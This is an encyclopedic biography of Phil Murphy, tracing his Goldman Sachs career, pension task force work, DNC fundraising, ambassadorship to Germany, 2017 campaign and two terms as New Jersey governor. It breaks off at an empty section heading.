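# Phil Murphy: career from Goldman Sachs to governor of New Jersey

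## Education, Goldman Sachs and Democratic Party finance

Phil Murphy (born 1957) is an American Democratic politician and former investment banker who served as governor of New Jersey from January 16, 2018 to January 20, 2026. He spent 23 years at Goldman Sachs. In 2005 he chaired a New Jersey state panel on public employees' pensions and health benefits. He ran fundraising for the Democratic National Committee from 2006 to 2009 and was US ambassador to Germany from 2009 to 2013.

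The governor of New Jersey serves a four-year term. After two terms in a row, the state constitution requires a four-year gap before the governor can serve again. The office is one of the more powerful governorships in the country. The only other executive official elected statewide is the lieutenant governor, who runs on the same ticket, so the governor chooses the attorney general, the treasurer and most department heads. The governor also chooses judges and county prosecutors, and all of these appointments need the state Senate's consent. The governor can veto a bill outright, return it with proposed changes, or strike single items from the budget. The governor can also use executive orders to direct state agencies and set up advisory bodies without a vote of the legislature.

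Murphy grew up in Massachusetts and paid for Harvard with part-time jobs and loans, according to WHYY's *NJ Elections*, a candidate biography. He graduated with a degree in economics in 1979 and earned an MBA from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in 1983.

### Goldman Sachs

Murphy first worked at Goldman as a summer associate in 1982 and joined full time in 1983, after Wharton. National Journal's *Gov. Phil Murphy* (2017) dates his start to the year before his degree, which fits the internship. He became a partner in 1992, when Goldman was still a partnership, so the partners supplied the firm's capital and were personally liable for its losses.

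In 1993 Goldman sent Murphy to run its Frankfurt office. "I was viewed to be the mop-up guy," he said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Classic Goldman archetype'* (2017), meaning the person the firm called on when a business was in trouble. Some senior partners doubted that Goldman could win much work in Germany against the local banks, especially Deutsche Bank. It found an opening in privatization. Murphy's office took part in a number of transactions with the Treuhandanstalt, an agency East Germany had set up in 1990, shortly before reunification, which was selling off the former state's firms. His territory later grew to include Austria, Switzerland and the post-communist economies of Central Europe. Within a few years Goldman was also co-lead underwriter of the $13 billion initial public offering of Deutsche Telekom, the German phone company, earning fees for helping to organize the sale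 of shares to investors.

Murphy moved to Hong Kong in 1997 as president of Goldman Sachs (Asia), just as a financial crisis spread through the region. The crisis hurt markets but created work for investment banks, which advised governments short of cash and bought cheap assets to resell. Goldman helped manage a $4 billion bond sale by South Korea in April 1998, a few months after the International Monetary Fund had approved a $57 billion rescue for the country. Michael Pettis, a finance professor in Beijing, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people date the return of confidence to that sale. National Journal adds that Murphy worked on privatizing Chinese government services.

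As head of an office, Murphy was less involved in the details of these deals than in managing staff, meeting regulators and cultivating officials and executives. One former partner described the job as mobilizing the whole firm on behalf of a client and explaining local conditions to the New York headquarters.

Murphy returned to New York in 1999 to head the brokerage business and joined the management committee, whose members included Hank Paulson, later US Treasury secretary, and Gary Cohn, later an adviser to President Trump. From 2001 he was co-head of investment management, which looked after money for pension funds, foundations, hedge funds and rich individuals. The Nation's *Can a Sanders Democrat Win the New Jersey Governor's Race?* (2017) puts the total of clients' money at $373 billion by 2003. The same profile argues that his division's lending to hedge funds helped fuel Wall Street's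 speculative bubble, but it gives no figure for the lending, and Murphy had given up daily management several years before the 2008 crash.

In the late 1990s, Goldman's partners argued over whether to sell shares to the public, and by 1998 the supporters of a sale had won. Murphy was among the opponents, who feared that it would damage the firm's culture and encourage risk-taking. Jon Corzine, the bond trader who then helped lead Goldman and later became governor of New Jersey himself, argued that the partnership held back growth and exposed partners to personal liability.

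Sources disagree about when Murphy retired from Goldman Sachs. The Associated Press' *Who is Phil Murphy?* and The Philadelphia Inquirer give 2003, while National Journal gives 2006. The Nation explains that he gave up his day-to-day role in 2003, stayed on as a senior director and left the firm altogether in 2006. The usual figure of 23 years fits only the later date. The difference matters because Murphy had dealings with New Jersey's government in between. As a senior director, he supported a tax break for Goldman's move to Jersey City, a position he was still defending as governor, according to BloombergQuint's *Governor Defends His Goldman-Era Support for New Jersey Tax Break*. He held the same title when he took on the state's pension problem in 2005.

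### The Yue Yuen investment

In September 1996 Goldman invested $55 million in Yue Yuen Industrial Holdings, a Taiwan-based company that made shoes for Nike, Adidas and Reebok. Murphy took over Goldman's Asian business the following year. Days before the Democratic primary of June 2017, his rival Jim Johnson attacked him over the investment. The fullest account is *Phil Murphy's rival just accused him of profiting from slave labor*, by the NJ Advance Media reporter Claude Brodesser-Akner.

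Two workers' rights groups, the Asia Monitor Resource Center and the Hong Kong Christian Industrial Committee, reported in 1997 that employees at Yue Yuen's factories in Dongguan, in southern China, earned between 13 and 20 cents an hour. About three quarters of the workers they interviewed said they would be fined or warned if they refused overtime on top of their 10- to 12-hour days. Half said they were never paid for overtime. Many remembered accidents in which machines cut off workers' fingers or hands.

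Murphy's part is much less clear. He declined to comment directly. His spokeswoman, Julie Roginsky, said that a committee in New York had made the investment well before he moved to Hong Kong and that he had no involvement. She called holding him accountable for other people's decisions "irresponsibly deceitful". Corzine confirmed that the decision was "very far away from Phil". But he told Brodesser-Akner that Henry Cornell, the Goldman banker who sat on Yue Yuen's board, reported to Murphy "administratively", although Cornell reported mainly to the private equity group that Paulson led.

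The reply deals with who made the investment, but Johnson's broader complaint was that Murphy had presided over the division while it profited. In HuffPost's *New Jersey Democrat Faces Criticism For Goldman Sachs Investment In Abusive Company*, Johnson's campaign manager said that record "undercuts what he says on the campaign trail to working families". Roginsky declined to say whether Murphy knew about the stake and the conditions in the factories. Medea Benjamin, a human rights activist who visited the Dongguan factories in 1997 and 1999, found it hard to believe that the head of Goldman's Asian business could have missed an investment of that size, or the press coverage of the factories. Her inference is reasonable, but she had no inside knowledge of the bank.

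Leslie T. Chang, who wrote a book about factory workers in Dongguan, thought Goldman's investment in Yue Yuen was reasonable and the company more honestly run than many Chinese firms of the time. But she visited between 2004 and 2006, after pressure on the shoe brands had forced improvements, so her visits are weak evidence about the years when Murphy was in Hong Kong. By May 2000, the director of the Hong Kong Christian Industrial Committee had called Yue Yuen a "paradise" compared with small companies in the area, but still considered it repressive toward labor.

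### The Benefits Review Task Force

In May 2005 Richard Codey, New Jersey's acting governor, named Murphy chair of the Benefits Review Task Force and asked it to find ways to fix a pension and health system whose costs were growing beyond what the state could afford. New Jersey's main plans were defined benefit plans, which promise a pension set by formula and require the employer to cover any shortfall. For teachers and most civil servants, the yearly pension was the average salary of their three best-paid years, multiplied by the number of years worked and divided by 55. A teacher with 30 years of service and an average of $66,000 would get $36,000 a year for life.

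A year later, the Joint Legislative Committee on Public Employee Benefits Reform (2006) traced how the pension shortfall developed. In fiscal year 2000 the plans held 111.4% of what they needed. A 1997 law had allowed the state and local governments to use the surplus in place of their own contributions, and over seven years they skipped about $8 billion in payments. In 2001 the legislature changed the divisor in the pension formula from 60 to 55 for both retirees and current workers. The change raised the pension of the teacher above from $33,000 to $36,000 and added more than $4.2 billion in liabilities across the system. Then the funds lost $20 billion on their investments. By June 2005 they held 82.3% of what they needed, and the gap was nearly $18 billion.

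Health costs made matters worse. PLANSPONSOR's *Garden State Pension Reform Panel Recommends Retirement Age Increase* reported that benefits, mostly health care, cost the state $2.4 billion a year out of a $28 billion budget. The state expected them to cost $6.4 billion a year, or a fifth of the budget, by 2010.

The governor's office published the report of the Benefits Review Task Force (2005) that December. Several of its more than 30 recommendations called on government to pay the full contribution every year, use accepted actuarial standards, and stop borrowing to fund pensions. The panel also wanted to keep the defined benefit plan. It rejected a two-tier system because it feared this would hurt morale and the recruitment of younger workers.

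Employees would have given up a good deal too. The main proposals were these:

- The age for retiring on an unreduced pension, then 55 for people with 25 years of service, would rise to 60. Police officers, firefighters and judges were exempt.
- The formula would use the best five years of pay instead of the best three. For someone whose salary rises 3% a year, that lowers the pension by a little under 3%, in line with the 2% to 3% that PLANSPONSOR reported.
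- All employees and retirees in the state health program would pay something toward their coverage, perhaps 5% of the cost.
- The state would end "boosting" (a large raise just before retirement to lift the pension) and "tacking" (adding up several part-time public jobs), and would stop giving pensions to outside contractors.

Murphy also suggested selling a state asset to cover part of the gap.

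The unions objected at once. Carla Katz, president of a large local of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), promised to "fight vigorously and loudly against any cuts". Many career employees argued in emails to the legislature in 2006 that they had always paid their own contributions and that changing the terms would break the state's commitment to them. Their argument has some support, because skipped employer contributions cost the plans more than the $6.8 billion total for all benefit increases since 1999, although investment losses were larger than either. John Wisniewski, a state assemblyman who ran against Murphy in 2017, later called the report "a straight Wall Street way of approaching a financial problem". His description fits the proposals on age and pay but leaves out the report's demand that government pay its share.

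The report was the starting point for the joint committee's work in 2006, and the New Jersey Senate Democrats' *Benefits Reform Panel to Take Testimony From Principal Author of Murphy Report* called it "an invaluable guide". But the committee's lawyers advised that the state could not constitutionally worsen the pensions of anyone with at least five years of service. Most of the savings would therefore have to come from newer employees, and the state pension division's slides, *State of the State Pension Systems* (2006), described the savings from a higher retirement age as "very long term". This pushed the legislature toward the two-tier system that the task force had rejected. Murphy told the committee in October 2006 that he generally disliked the idea, but that doing nothing would be worse.

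The committee's list went further than his in places, with a retirement age of 62 and a return to the less generous divisor of 60 for new members. The state later raised the retirement age and changed how it calculated pensions from salary, but it mostly did not sell assets and did not make full yearly payments until Murphy was governor. In 2017 Hetty Rosenstein, the CWA's state director, told The Nation that most of the report's measures had become law, especially in 2011 under the Republican governor Chris Christie. Her union had opposed the report but was by then backing its chairman.

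### Raising money for the Democrats

The DNC's national finance chair is the party's chief fundraiser and spends much of the time asking wealthy people for money. Howard Dean, the former Vermont governor and presidential candidate who led the committee, recruited Murphy, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The party announced his nomination in May 2006, and the committee's members elected him by mail. Murphy began by asking people he knew from university and Goldman, and within his first year he had substantially narrowed the DNC's money gap with its Republican counterpart.

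Murphy had joined the DNC during a dispute over how to spend its money. Howard Dean wanted to build the party in all 50 states, including those where Democrats rarely won. Roll Call's *Vindication for Howard Dean and His 50-State Strategy* (2008) describes how the DNC paid for three or four new staff members in nearly every state party (field organizers, press aides, fundraisers and technology specialists) and trained them to use a modernized national voter file. Dean said he had copied almost all of this from the Republicans.

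Senator Charles Schumer and Representative Rahm Emanuel, who were running the party's Senate and House campaigns, opposed Dean. Fortune's Nina Easton (2007), in *Ex-Goldman Sachs honcho's donkey fight*, describes the quarrel as a fight over scarce money, which Dean was moving from key swing states to places that included Republican strongholds. Murphy raised the money for Dean's plan but refused to argue about it in public.

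Democrats won back both houses of Congress in November 2006. According to The Nation's *The Dean Legacy*, the result seemed to settle the argument in Dean's favor. James Carville, the party strategist, disagreed and said that Democrats could have won even more seats if Dean had not wasted money in the Deep South. The result is compatible with both views. Organizers in states where the party was weak were also meant to produce results over several elections, so a single year was not much of a test.

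Murphy told The Nation of his time in Democratic Party finance, "We raised almost $300 million in my three years there." That sum covers the whole fundraising operation and does not show how much he brought in himself. He and his wife had also given nearly $1.5 million to Democratic candidates and party organizations by 2009.

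## Ambassador to Germany and the 2017 campaign for governor

President Obama announced on July 9, 2009 that he would nominate Murphy as ambassador to Germany. The main objection was that Murphy had just spent three years raising money for Obama's party. DW's *Diplomatic posting* (2009) placed the nomination in a long tradition of presidents of both parties giving attractive embassies to their fundraisers. The Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich daily, ran the story on its front page under the headline "The Dollar Diplomat". According to Catherine Mayer's *Europe's Ambassadorial Angst* in Time, the paper also claimed that the State Department was critical of Obama's choices and that a slow check of Murphy's complicated finances was delaying the announcement. Mary Boyle of the watchdog group Common Cause told The Washington Times (2009) that "big givers expect something back". The White House replied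 that its nominees were qualified.

Murphy knew Germany from running Goldman's Frankfurt office in the 1990s. When Der Spiegel reported in May that he topped Obama's shortlist, he had already canceled two engagements in the country because, he said, he had "been told urgently not to leave America", according to The Local's *Obama's top pick for ambassador to Germany* (2009). John Kornblum, a former US ambassador in Berlin, said at the time that Murphy had worked on German-American relations for many years and was "a good choice". This experience qualified him for the post, but he would probably not have been on the shortlist without his fundraising. His successor in 2013, John Emerson, was also a longtime Democratic donor, according to DW's *New US ambassador to Berlin* (2013).

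Murphy arrived in Berlin on August 21 in a Gulfstream private jet and formally took up the post on September 3. By the end of the month, Kornblum was complaining about him in private. Sidney Blumenthal, an informal adviser to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, passed the complaints on to her in a memo, *New German Foreign Minister* (2009), which the U.S. Department of State released years later. According to the memo, Chancellor Angela Merkel had "looked askance" at the jet. Over a long lunch, Kornblum had advised Murphy on how to organize his office and deal with German leaders, but Murphy had not taken his specific suggestions. Murphy was also proudly calling himself an investment banker, a year after the financial crash, without realizing how poorly this was received in Germany. These accounts are second-hand, some come from Kornblum, whose advice Murphy had not followed, and Murphy had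 been in the job for less than a month.

In his 2009 testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (*Testimony of Philip Dunton Murphy*), he had promised to put considerable energy into public diplomacy, especially among Germans too young to remember the Cold War. He kept that promise. The embassy's list of his *Speeches & Texts* had more than 100 entries by January 2013, on subjects from Afghanistan to shale gas. One was a speech on why Europe still mattered to the United States, given on November 8, 2010 to a forum of the Free Democrats (FDP), the junior party in Merkel's coalition. Three weeks later, some of the party's deputies wanted him to leave his post.

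### The leaked cables

On November 28, 2010, Der Spiegel and four newspapers in other countries began publishing material from about 251,000 State Department documents that WikiLeaks had obtained. Friedmann, Goetz and colleagues, in *How America Views the Germans*, counted 1,719 from the Berlin embassy. State Department custom is to put the ambassador's name on an embassy's cables, whoever drafted them, so the press attributed much to Murphy that he may not have written.

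The cable behind many of the headlines, US Embassy Berlin's *Cablegate* (2009), shows the problem. It is a profile of Guido Westerwelle, the FDP leader who was about to become foreign minister, and it went out on September 18, 2009, 15 days after Murphy took up his post. The head of the embassy's political section classified it. It draws on a speech from May and a meeting in June, both before Murphy arrived. Its harshest phrases also come from different people:

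- "Short on substance" is the embassy's own judgment, but of the May speech. The cable infers that Westerwelle's grasp of foreign policy "still requires deepening".
- "Arrogant" was the view of desk officers at the German foreign ministry, and the cable warns that political bias may have driven it.
- The complaint that he lacked gravitas came from a foreign policy analyst in Berlin.
- The "aggressive temperament" is something his family said he had inherited from his father.

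The cable predicted that Westerwelle would be a friend who criticized the United States when German interests were at stake. Der Spiegel's *A Superpower's View of the World* (2010) nevertheless reported "short on substance" as Murphy's judgment of the minister's thoughts. An even harsher phrase, "incompetent, vain and critical of America", was widely repeated, but The Local makes clear that it was Der Spiegel's description of the cables.

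The remarks about Merkel were milder. The best known was that she avoided risk and was "not very creative". IRNA's *US envoy to Germany refuses to apologize over Wikileaks revelations* (2010) attributed this to Murphy but gave no date for the cable, so it may not come from his time in Berlin. According to other reports, he called her "insecure".

The revelation of an informant was more serious for the coalition. In October 2009, while Merkel and Westerwelle were negotiating their government program, the FDP's note-taker met US diplomats, read to them from his notes and handed over internal papers. He described an argument in which Westerwelle wanted American nuclear weapons out of Germany, Interior Minister Wolfgang Schäuble defended them as a deterrent against Iran, and Merkel cut the discussion short. A cable signed by Murphy said the embassy would seek further meetings, and the source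 came back a week later with a list of his party's demands. The informant was Helmut Metzner, who was Westerwelle's chief of staff by 2010. He lost that job after admitting his role, Taipei Times (2010) reported.

Murphy's response changed over ten days. On the day the leak began, he told Bild am Sonntag that he regretted the leak and that it would be uncomfortable "for me personally", according to The Local's *US ambassador braces for Wikileaks revelations* (2010). In a better-known interview with Der Spiegel, he later called himself "a big boy" and said that "the buck stops with me". He said of his staff, "I am not going to apologize for one speck of what they've done." IRNA, Iran's state news agency, presented this as a refusal to apologize at all, though he was speaking of his staff's work and had taken responsibility himself.

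Some FDP deputies called for Washington to recall Murphy. One of them, Hans-Michael Goldmann, complained that Murphy had not apologized to the German parliament. In the Hamburger Abendblatt of December 4, Murphy called the demands "unfounded" and said, "I'm not going anywhere" (Borrud, *Recall dismissed*, 2010). A government spokesman had already said that a recall would be unjustified. On December 5, in Welt am Sonntag, Murphy apologized for the leak. This was compatible with what he had told Der Spiegel, since the leak was Washington's failure and the reporting was his staff's job. Three days later, he called Westerwelle a true friend in an interview with the magazine Bunte. AFP's *US ambassador to Berlin seeks to cap WikiLeaks damage* (2010) treated the interview as damage control.

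Westerwelle had little interest in prolonging the quarrel. Clinton had telephoned him before publication to express regret, and he told her he expected no apology, according to *US relations unharmed by Wikileaks disclosures*. Kornblum was more pessimistic and thought diplomats would have to rebuild trust from zero. Murphy later called the episode "incredibly awkward and embarrassing" but said relations ended up stronger than ever. He is not a neutral judge of that, but he did stay in Berlin for almost three more years, and in 2022 Germany gave him one of the higher grades of its Order of Merit.

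### The euro crisis and the surveillance disclosures

During Murphy's term, several euro countries could no longer borrow at rates they could afford. Germany wanted them to cut their deficits first, while the Obama administration put more weight on growth, even if that meant more debt. Murphy called the choice "a false debate" in a 2013 interview with The Politic, a student magazine at Yale, and said that Europe needed both fiscal consolidation and growth. This position was convenient for an American ambassador in Berlin because it partly agreed with both governments. But it left open when to cut spending, which matters because cuts in a recession can reduce growth.

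In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents about the scale of US electronic surveillance from Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor. The reports alleged that American agencies had stored data on up to 500 million German phone calls, emails and text messages a month. Murphy knew how sensitive the subject was. In 2010 the European Parliament had voted down an agreement giving US investigators access to European bank-transfer data. He had reported to Washington that Merkel was furious with members of her own party alliance who voted against it, according to The Washington Times (2010).

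Murphy gave his fullest public answer on the NSA during his last week of work in Berlin, in a joint interview with Westerwelle, Bild am Sonntag's *We will not let up in our investigations* (2013). He said he was "very surprised" by the reports and that the United States had to rebuild trust. Asked for an apology, he said both sides needed the facts first. Asked to guarantee that Washington had not bugged Merkel or her ministers, he left it to Obama to speak for the country. He was disappointed in Snowden because there were "right and wrong ways to express your disagreement". A document that reportedly ranked Germany as a third-class partner had angered him most.

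Murphy's refusal to give a guarantee looks prudent in hindsight. In October, after his term had formally ended on August 26, the German government said it had information that US intelligence might have monitored Merkel's phone. The interview doesn't show whether he knew or suspected this.

### Building a name in New Jersey

New Jersey Democrats had mentioned Murphy as a possible candidate for governor in 2013, but he did not run. In 2014 he and his wife, Tammy, founded New Start New Jersey, a nonprofit policy group that held events around the state, including one with the singer Jon Bon Jovi. As a nonprofit of this kind, it could not endorse or fund candidates, but Murphy intended it to make him better known. In emails that hackers stole from the Democratic strategist John Podesta and that became public in 2016, Murphy had described his ambitions for governor as "very serious but not yet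 committed" and said the group would help his name recognition.

Murphy launched New Way for New Jersey, an openly political group, in September 2015. It held town halls, some by telephone on Sunday evenings, and collected signatures against the Republican governor, Chris Christie, who was then often out of the state for presidential politics. In one petition, the group told Christie to "do your job or quit". It folded after Murphy declared his candidacy in May 2016, more than a year before the primary and before any other candidate.

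Few voters knew Murphy at the start of the campaign, and his Goldman Sachs background was a weakness because the last executive from the bank to govern the state, Jon Corzine, had left office unpopular. The favorites were Steven Fulop, the mayor of Jersey City in the north, and Stephen Sweeney, the state Senate president, whose base was in the south. Max Pizarro of the New York Observer called Murphy "everyone's number two choice", who could take the lead if either man faltered.

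Fulop withdrew on September 28, 2016, and endorsed Murphy. Within days, the county parties of North Jersey and the largest ones in the center of the state backed Murphy. Sweeney withdrew on October 6, citing that support, and also endorsed Murphy. All 21 county parties eventually backed him.

### How the county line worked

These endorsements mattered because they affected where candidates appeared on the primary ballot. Most states list primary candidates by office, with everyone running for governor together. In 19 of New Jersey's 21 counties, officials instead printed a grid. The candidates endorsed by the county party, from governor down to local posts, shared a single column or row known as the county line, usually in a prominent position. Their rivals appeared elsewhere on the grid, sometimes several columns away and beside people running for unrelated offices.

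A voter who recognized one name on the line, such as a sheriff or state senator, could follow the line and also choose the party's candidate for governor. This effect was probably strongest when voters knew little about the race. Shortly before the 2017 primary, The New York Times reported that a majority still did not know whom to support.

Some county parties awarded the line at conventions, while in others the chair largely decided. Either way, a candidate for governor first had to win over a fairly small number of party officials, which a newcomer with time and money could do. Once Murphy had the line in most of the large counties, a rival would have had to beat him from a worse position on nearly every ballot.

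### The charge of buying the election

Four well-known Democrats remained in the race: Murphy, Assemblyman John Wisniewski, state senator Raymond Lesniak and Jim Johnson, a former US Treasury official. Johnson and Wisniewski used the state's matching program, which gives candidates who accept a spending limit two public dollars for each private dollar they raise. Murphy opted out, and by May he had raised $19 million, including $15 million of his own money.

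| Candidate | Votes | Share | Spending | Spending per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phil Murphy | 243,643 | 48.4% | $21.7 million | $89 |
| Jim Johnson | 110,250 | 21.9% | $3.2 million | $29 |
| John Wisniewski | 108,532 | 21.5% | $2.1 million | $19 |
| Raymond Lesniak | 24,318 | 4.8% | $0.7 million | $30 |

The spending figures come from the New Jersey Election Law Enforcement Commission and run to June 23, 2017, just after the June 6 primary.

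Murphy's rivals said he was buying the election, and in a televised debate in May they accused him of buying off party bosses. He had given $1.5 million to some local candidates and to county party organizations, which awarded the line. The gifts do not prove that he traded money for endorsements, since county parties had other reasons to want a nominee who could pay for his own campaign. But none of his opponents could match the advantage the gifts gave him with the people making the endorsements.

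Murphy had pledged to accept no dark money, meaning political spending by groups that hide their donors, and said he was holding his campaign "to a higher standard". In the debate he defended himself mainly by taking very progressive positions. Neither reply addressed the complaint about how much of his own money he was spending and where some of it went.

He also had support that is harder to attribute to money, including that of both of the state's US senators, former vice presidents Joe Biden and Al Gore, and most of the large unions. It is impossible to say how much each advantage contributed. The vote was closer than it looks from the gap between first and second place, because Johnson, Wisniewski and Lesniak together won 243,100 votes, only 543 fewer than Murphy.

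### The general election

Murphy promised a $15 minimum wage, guaranteed paid sick leave, legal recreational marijuana, full state payments into the pension funds and a public bank that would lend to businesses and students. His running mate, former state Assembly speaker Sheila Oliver, became the first woman of color to win statewide office in New Jersey.

The Republican nominee, Kim Guadagno, was Christie's lieutenant governor. Christie's approval ratings had fallen to record lows, so she ran as a moderate, kept her distance from both him and President Trump, and attacked Murphy's years at Goldman. She had also criticized Murphy for seeming to compare Trump's campaign with the early rise of the Nazis. On November 7, 2017, Murphy won by 56.0% to 41.9%. Turnout was 38.5%, the lowest on record for a New Jersey governor's race. He was the first person since Brendan Byrne in 1973 to win the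 governorship without having held elected office before.

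## Two terms as governor of New Jersey

Murphy took office on January 16, 2018 with Democratic majorities in both houses of the legislature, and his hardest early fights were with them. Stephen Sweeney, who had stood aside for him in 2016, still ran the Senate. In New Jersey Globe's *Read the transcript of Gov. Phil Murphy’s exit interview* (2026), Murphy said he had kept about 50 of 52 campaign promises. This was his own rough count ("something like that", he added), and he counted promises as kept no matter how long they took. He named two exceptions, the public bank and his opposition to the bear hunt, which he brought back after what he described as near-fatal encounters with bears.

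### The main promises

The minimum wage was $8.60 an hour when Murphy took office. Sweeney and the Assembly speaker, Craig Coughlin, were willing to raise it to $15 but wanted slower schedules for small businesses, seasonal employers and farms. Murphy accepted that and signed the law in February 2019. The main rate passed $15 in January 2024 and reached $15.92 in 2026. The state constitution already tied the wage to inflation, so without the new law it would still have risen to a little over $11 by now.

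The tax on millionaires took longer. Murphy wanted to raise the rate on income above $1 million from 8.97% to 10.75%. Sweeney had backed similar bills when Governor Christie was certain to veto them, but he turned against the idea after Congress limited the federal deduction for state and local taxes in late 2017, which made New Jersey's taxes more expensive for high earners. The dispute almost shut down the state government in the summer of 2018 and ended with the higher rate applying only to income above $5 million. The legislature refused to lower that threshold in 2019 but agreed to $1 million in September 2020, after the pandemic had created a budget shortfall. In return, many families with children got a rebate of up to $500.

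In his last State of the State address, Murphy argued that the tax had worked because New Jersey had more millionaires than ever, according to WHYY's *In final State of the State speech, New Jersey Gov. Phil Murphy*. This is weak evidence because rising share and house prices create millionaires in any state, and the total could grow even if the tax drove some millionaires out.

Murphy had promised to legalize recreational marijuana within 100 days of taking office, but it took more than three years. Senate leaders canceled a vote in March 2019 because some Democrats were opposed and the bill lacked the votes to pass. The legislature then put the question on the ballot, and about two thirds of voters approved it in November 2020. Murphy and the legislature argued for the next few months over penalties for users under 21, and he signed the laws on February 22, 2021. Legal sales to adults began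 in April 2022.

Murphy most regrets his promise of a public bank. Such a bank takes state deposits that would otherwise sit in commercial banks and lends the money for public purposes. His model was North Dakota, whose bank is more than 100 years old and offers cheap student loans. In November 2019 he set up a board to plan the bank, but the legislature never passed a law to charter it. Murphy told New Jersey Globe that "we got a version of it done", though not the one he wanted, and called it the best example of something that looks easier from outside government.

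Murphy blamed the early friction with Sweeney partly on a lack of money and said it lasted about "a budget and a half". That seems too short, since the dispute over the millionaires' tax alone took three budgets.

### Pensions, taxes and the surplus

In 2005, Murphy's task force told New Jersey to pay its full pension contribution every year. As governor he did this for five years in a row, which the state had not done since 1996. *As the curtain falls, Murphy stakes his legacy on results* (Blackburn, 2026) puts contributions over his two terms at $47 billion. A full payment is the amount actuaries calculate the state owes for that year, including an installment on the old shortfall. Even with these payments, New Jersey's pension funds still hold far less than they need to cover promised benefits.

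Rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, raised New Jersey's credit rating nine times in three years under Murphy, after cutting it 11 times under Christie. It remained one of the lowest-rated states. The agencies are the closest there is to independent judges of Murphy's management of the state's finances, but they assess the risk to bondholders, not whether residents got good value for their taxes.

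Murphy says he inherited a surplus of $409 million and left one of just under $7 billion. The last budget before he took office was about $35 billion and his own last budget was about $59 billion, so the surplus grew from roughly four days of spending to six weeks.

Good management was only part of the reason for this. New Jersey received more than $6 billion in flexible federal pandemic aid, and tax revenue surged in 2021 and 2022. In late 2020 the state also borrowed about $4 billion to cover an expected collapse in revenue, but the drop was much smaller than it had feared. Many other states built up large reserves in the same years. Murphy's final budget planned to spend over $1 billion more than the state expected to collect, and to cover the difference from the surplus. A $7 billion reserve can cover a gap of that size for several years, but not through a serious recession. In his final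 address, Murphy told lawmakers that the need to spend within the state's means had "never been more urgent".

Republicans said Murphy would be remembered for higher spending, higher taxes and fees, and a secretive budget process. Spending did rise, with the budget growing by more than two thirds in eight years while consumer prices rose by about a third. Much of the extra money went to pensions, to schools (nearly $4 billion more a year) and to property tax relief, which reached $4.3 billion in his last budget. Anthony Bucco, the Republican leader in the Senate, told WHYY that the full pension payments had been good for New Jersey, but that the state was "teetering on the edge". He asked who the state was now stronger and fairer for.

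Murphy's record on property taxes is harder to defend. The average bill passed $10,000 in 2024. He complained that such figures leave out relief payments. That is a fair objection for the homeowners who get them, but the state also has to fund the relief from its budget every year. He thought any governor could lower the bills only so far, because New Jersey's more than 560 municipalities run their own police, schools and public works, and residents like it that way.

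He also left behind a troubled state-run health plan for local government employees. Its premiums had risen so much that many towns were leaving, which pushes up costs for those that stay. Blackburn reports that officials feared a "death spiral", and Murphy said he worried about the plan's solvency.

### The pandemic

Murphy declared a state of emergency over COVID-19 on March 9, 2020. On March 21 he ordered residents to stay at home, with exceptions such as buying food or going to essential work, and closed nonessential shops. Most governors issued similar orders within weeks. New Jersey was among the states that the virus hit first and hardest. The state had counted 10,000 deaths by mid-May, and eventually more than 35,000 residents died, or about one in 265.

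The most serious criticism concerns nursing homes. On March 31, 2020, when hospitals were close to running out of beds, the state health department told nursing homes not to refuse new or returning residents because of a COVID diagnosis. John DiMaio, the Republican leader in the Assembly, blames "despotic pandemic policies" for thousands of deaths in adult care facilities and says the state should have isolated patients before sending them back. Murphy said at the time that the state had told homes to keep infected residents apart, with separate staff. Many homes lacked the space or workers to do so. But employees also carried the virus in from outside, so DiMaio's "thousands" is a guess, and nobody can say how many deaths the directive caused.

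The evidence is much firmer for the veterans' homes, which the state ran itself. Scores of veterans died there, and a federal report partly blamed negligence and dysfunction, according to Blackburn. The state paid millions of dollars in settlements.

Murphy commissioned an outside review, which the law firm Montgomery McCracken led and published in March 2024. He says he first read it the day it came out and that no other government he knows of did anything comparable. The reviewers credited officials with working hard under great pressure, but found that the state had been unprepared and was still underprepared for another emergency. They made 33 recommendations. In January 2026 Murphy told New Jersey Globe there was "no question" that he was leaving the state better prepared than he had found it. This is compatible with the review's finding, since New Jersey could have improved since 2018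 and still not be ready.

Murphy was also certain that his decisions had saved lives, but added that after so many deaths there were "no victory laps". He wished officials had known more early on, but did not name a decision he would change.

### Approval ratings and the 2021 election

The first months of the pandemic made Murphy popular. In April 2020, 71% of residents approved of his work in a Monmouth University poll, up from 41% the previous September. Many governors got a similar boost that later faded, as Murphy's did.

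On November 2, 2021, Murphy beat Jack Ciattarelli, a former Republican assemblyman, by 51.2% to 48.0%. He was the first Democrat to win a second term as governor since Byrne in 1977, but several polls had put him well ahead, and Joe Biden had carried the state by 16 points a year earlier. Sweeney lost his Senate seat the same day to a truck driver who had spent very little on his campaign.

Blackburn attributes the close result to high property taxes, the pandemic and national political trends. Ciattarelli had focused on property taxes, often citing Murphy's 2019 remark that New Jersey was probably not the right state for people who cared only about tax rates. But the national trend probably mattered most. Compared with the presidential election, the Democratic margin fell by about 13 points in New Jersey and about 12 in Virginia, which also elected a governor that day. The two states had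 different candidates and taxes, so the similar swings suggest that voters were reacting largely to something other than Murphy.

By 2025, Murphy's approval was below 50% in most polls, and about as many people disapproved of him as approved. Mikie Sherrill, a Democratic congresswoman, still comfortably beat Ciattarelli in the election to succeed him.

### Trains and tolls

Murphy had promised to fix NJ Transit, the state's rail and bus agency, even if it killed him. When reporters reminded him of this in 2026, he said the agency he inherited had too few engineers, old equipment and little chance of meeting a federal deadline for safety technology, and that all of this had changed or was changing. His administration said more than 90% of trains had run on time over the previous six months.

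Breakdowns on NJ Transit disrupted travel for many commuters in the summer of 2024. Murphy attributed about 65% of the problems to Amtrak, which owns much of the track and overhead wire, and about 25% to NJ Transit. In May 2025, a strike by engineers stopped all NJ Transit trains for three days. Sherrill gave the agency an F in a campaign debate. Murphy has a better case on funding, because in 2024 he and the legislature created a tax on the most profitable companies to close the agency's deficit.

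Murphy was less willing to help pay for New York's trains. New York planned to charge drivers entering the busiest part of Manhattan and spend the money on its transit system. New Jersey sued in July 2023 to stop the plan, arguing that its commuters would pay and its towns would get extra traffic and pollution. The toll began in January 2025 anyway. Murphy still calls New York's transit authority "moochers". His wife, Tammy, disagrees with him about the toll.

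### Public records and the county line

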